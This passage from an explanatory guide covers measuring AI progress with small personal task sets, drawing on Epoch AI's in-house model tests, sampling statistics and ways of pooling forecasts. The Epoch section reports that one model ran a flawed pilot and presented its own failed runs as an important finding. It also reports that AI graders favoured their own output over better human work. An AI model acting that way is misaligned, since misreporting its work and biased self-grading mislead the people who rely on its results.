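Hard tasks alone aren't enough, because a small set can't be both precise and wide-ranging. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty detect small improvements around that level but miss improvements at other levels. Varying the difficulty covers a wider range, but the results are noisier because there are fewer questions at each level. For a dozen tasks, a sensible compromise might be six that AI can partly do now, three that it does well and three far beyond it. The last three will probably be useless this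 year but informative later.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried something similar with its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

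Graders checked the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. For instance, when Astra ran a pilot experiment, it allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

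Epoch published another round in November, again testing six models and grading by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. They came closest in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models matched a contractor's level. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings.

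Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are nearly level on Epoch's index. GDPx put them in the opposite order:

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own work | 82% | 65% |
| GDPx | 16.4% | 19.3% |

So a researcher at Epoch who chose a model by its index score might have seen no reason to prefer Fable 5.2, and one who used GDPx might have chosen the wrong model. Some of the 17 points could be luck, because with 11 tasks, failing one completely instead of doing it perfectly lowers the average by 9 points. But Epoch's staff have good reason to trust a test on their own work over a general one, as a chip designer would to prefer GDPx's chip design results.

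How a test scores partial success can also change how fast progress looks. If the tasks and standards were the same in both rounds, the best Fable model's score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, but it still completed no tasks to Epoch's standard. A manager who wants to hand over whole tasks would have seen no progress, while an employee who uses AI for first drafts might have noticed a lot. Someone with a personal test set should record both the share of requirements met and the number of tasks completed.

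Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing mastered tasks saves effort, but if a tester keeps doing it, AI will always appear to fail nearly everything. Suppose AI learns to do four of a dozen tasks. Its success rate is 33% on the full set, but zero if the tester drops those four. It is better to record the mastered tasks and count them in the total.

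Having an AI model do the grading could hide the failures the test is meant to find. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

### What a personal test can't correct

A fixed test set measures how well AI does a person's own kind of work. A novelist's test set doesn't measure how much AI has improved at coding, so its results still need reweighting before they can be used to judge AI in general.

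The test also measures a model working alone, whereas most people correct its mistakes and ask again. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 avoided this limitation by having people work with a randomly assigned model. One person can't copy that design, because after solving a problem with one model, they would already know the answer when they tried the other. A team could do it by giving several people the same task and assigning each a model at random.

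A dozen tasks can't detect small improvements either. A quick way to check whether a result could be luck is to count only the tasks where one model passed and the other failed. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other. The new model would then have a 1 in 8 chance of winning all of them if there were three, and a 1 in 32 chance if there were five.

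### Asking people with different work

The remaining way to fill the gaps is to ask other people. Averaging their opinions works well when their errors cancel out. In AI Digest's survey, the combined forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because some people had guessed too low and others too high. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both gave too little probability to AI's eventual achievements, so averaging the two groups' forecasts would still have produced too low a probability.

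Averaging several people's estimates cancels the errors from task mix only if the group's combined mix is close to the reference mix. In the worked example, the programmer estimates a gain of 33.5 points and the novelist 9. If we add a third person who uses AI only for advice and sees a gain of 5, the three estimates average 15.8, but the true figure is 10.5. The average is too high because coding makes up 27% of the group's combined tasks but only 10% of the reference mix, and adding more programmers would raise it further.

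A better method is to ask each person only about the work they know. The programmer reports a 40-point gain in coding, the novelist 10 points in writing and the third person 5 in advice. Weighting those answers by the reference mix gives 0.1 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 10.5. The programmers' answers now count for 10% of the total weight, however many programmers are in the group.

Large groups help less than one might expect if people share the same sources of error. Suppose each person's estimate is typically wrong by σ points, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The typical error of the average of *n* people is

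σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

With σ at 20 points, it falls like this:

| People | Errors unrelated (ρ = 0) | Errors related (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 15.8 |
| 25 | 4 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 2 | 14.2 |

If the correlation between people's errors is ρ, a group of any size is at most as informative as 1/ρ people whose errors are unrelated. The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler described this limit in 1985. When ρ is 0.5, for example, the limit is two people. Four people from different fields may therefore be more useful than 100 followers of the same AI newsletter, who probably do similar work and have read the same news.

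People asked only about their own field can still share an error. The developers in METR's first trial mistakenly believed that AI had saved them time, and averaging their answers would have kept that mistake. It therefore helps to ask people for checkable details instead of a general opinion, such as what work they last gave to AI and how much of the result they kept.

### A procedure for an afternoon

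The whole exercise can be done roughly in about three and a half hours:

1. **Write down the question and a first guess (15 minutes).** Name the work, the dates and the unit. For example, "By how many percentage points has AI's success rate on this firm's work risen in the past year?"
2. **Set the reference mix (20 minutes).** List three to six kinds of task and estimate the share of working hours each takes.
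3. **Run a small test (60 minutes).** Choose six tasks from the past month, including at least two that AI failed. Write down the requirements, then give the tasks to a current model and to one from about a year ago, if a service still offers it.
4. **Grade the answers (45 minutes).** Have someone else hide the names and shuffle them first. Keep the tasks and answers for the next model.
5. **Fill in the missing kinds of task (50 minutes).** Look for a test of that particular work, and ask two people who do it what AI could and couldn't do for them a year ago and what it can do now. Write down a low and a high figure instead of a single number.
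6. **Calculate a range (20 minutes).** Multiply the gains by their shares and add them up, once with the low figures and once with the high ones.

Suppose the novelist does this for the firm whose work is half coding. They measure gains of 10 points in writing and 5 in advice, and borrow a range of 30 to 50 for coding. Weighted by their shares of the firm's work, writing and advice together add 4 points and coding adds 15 to 25, so the estimated total is 19 to 29. Six tasks and two conversations are too few to show whether the true figure is nearer 19 or 29, but the novelist now has good reason to think that their first guess of 9 was much too low.
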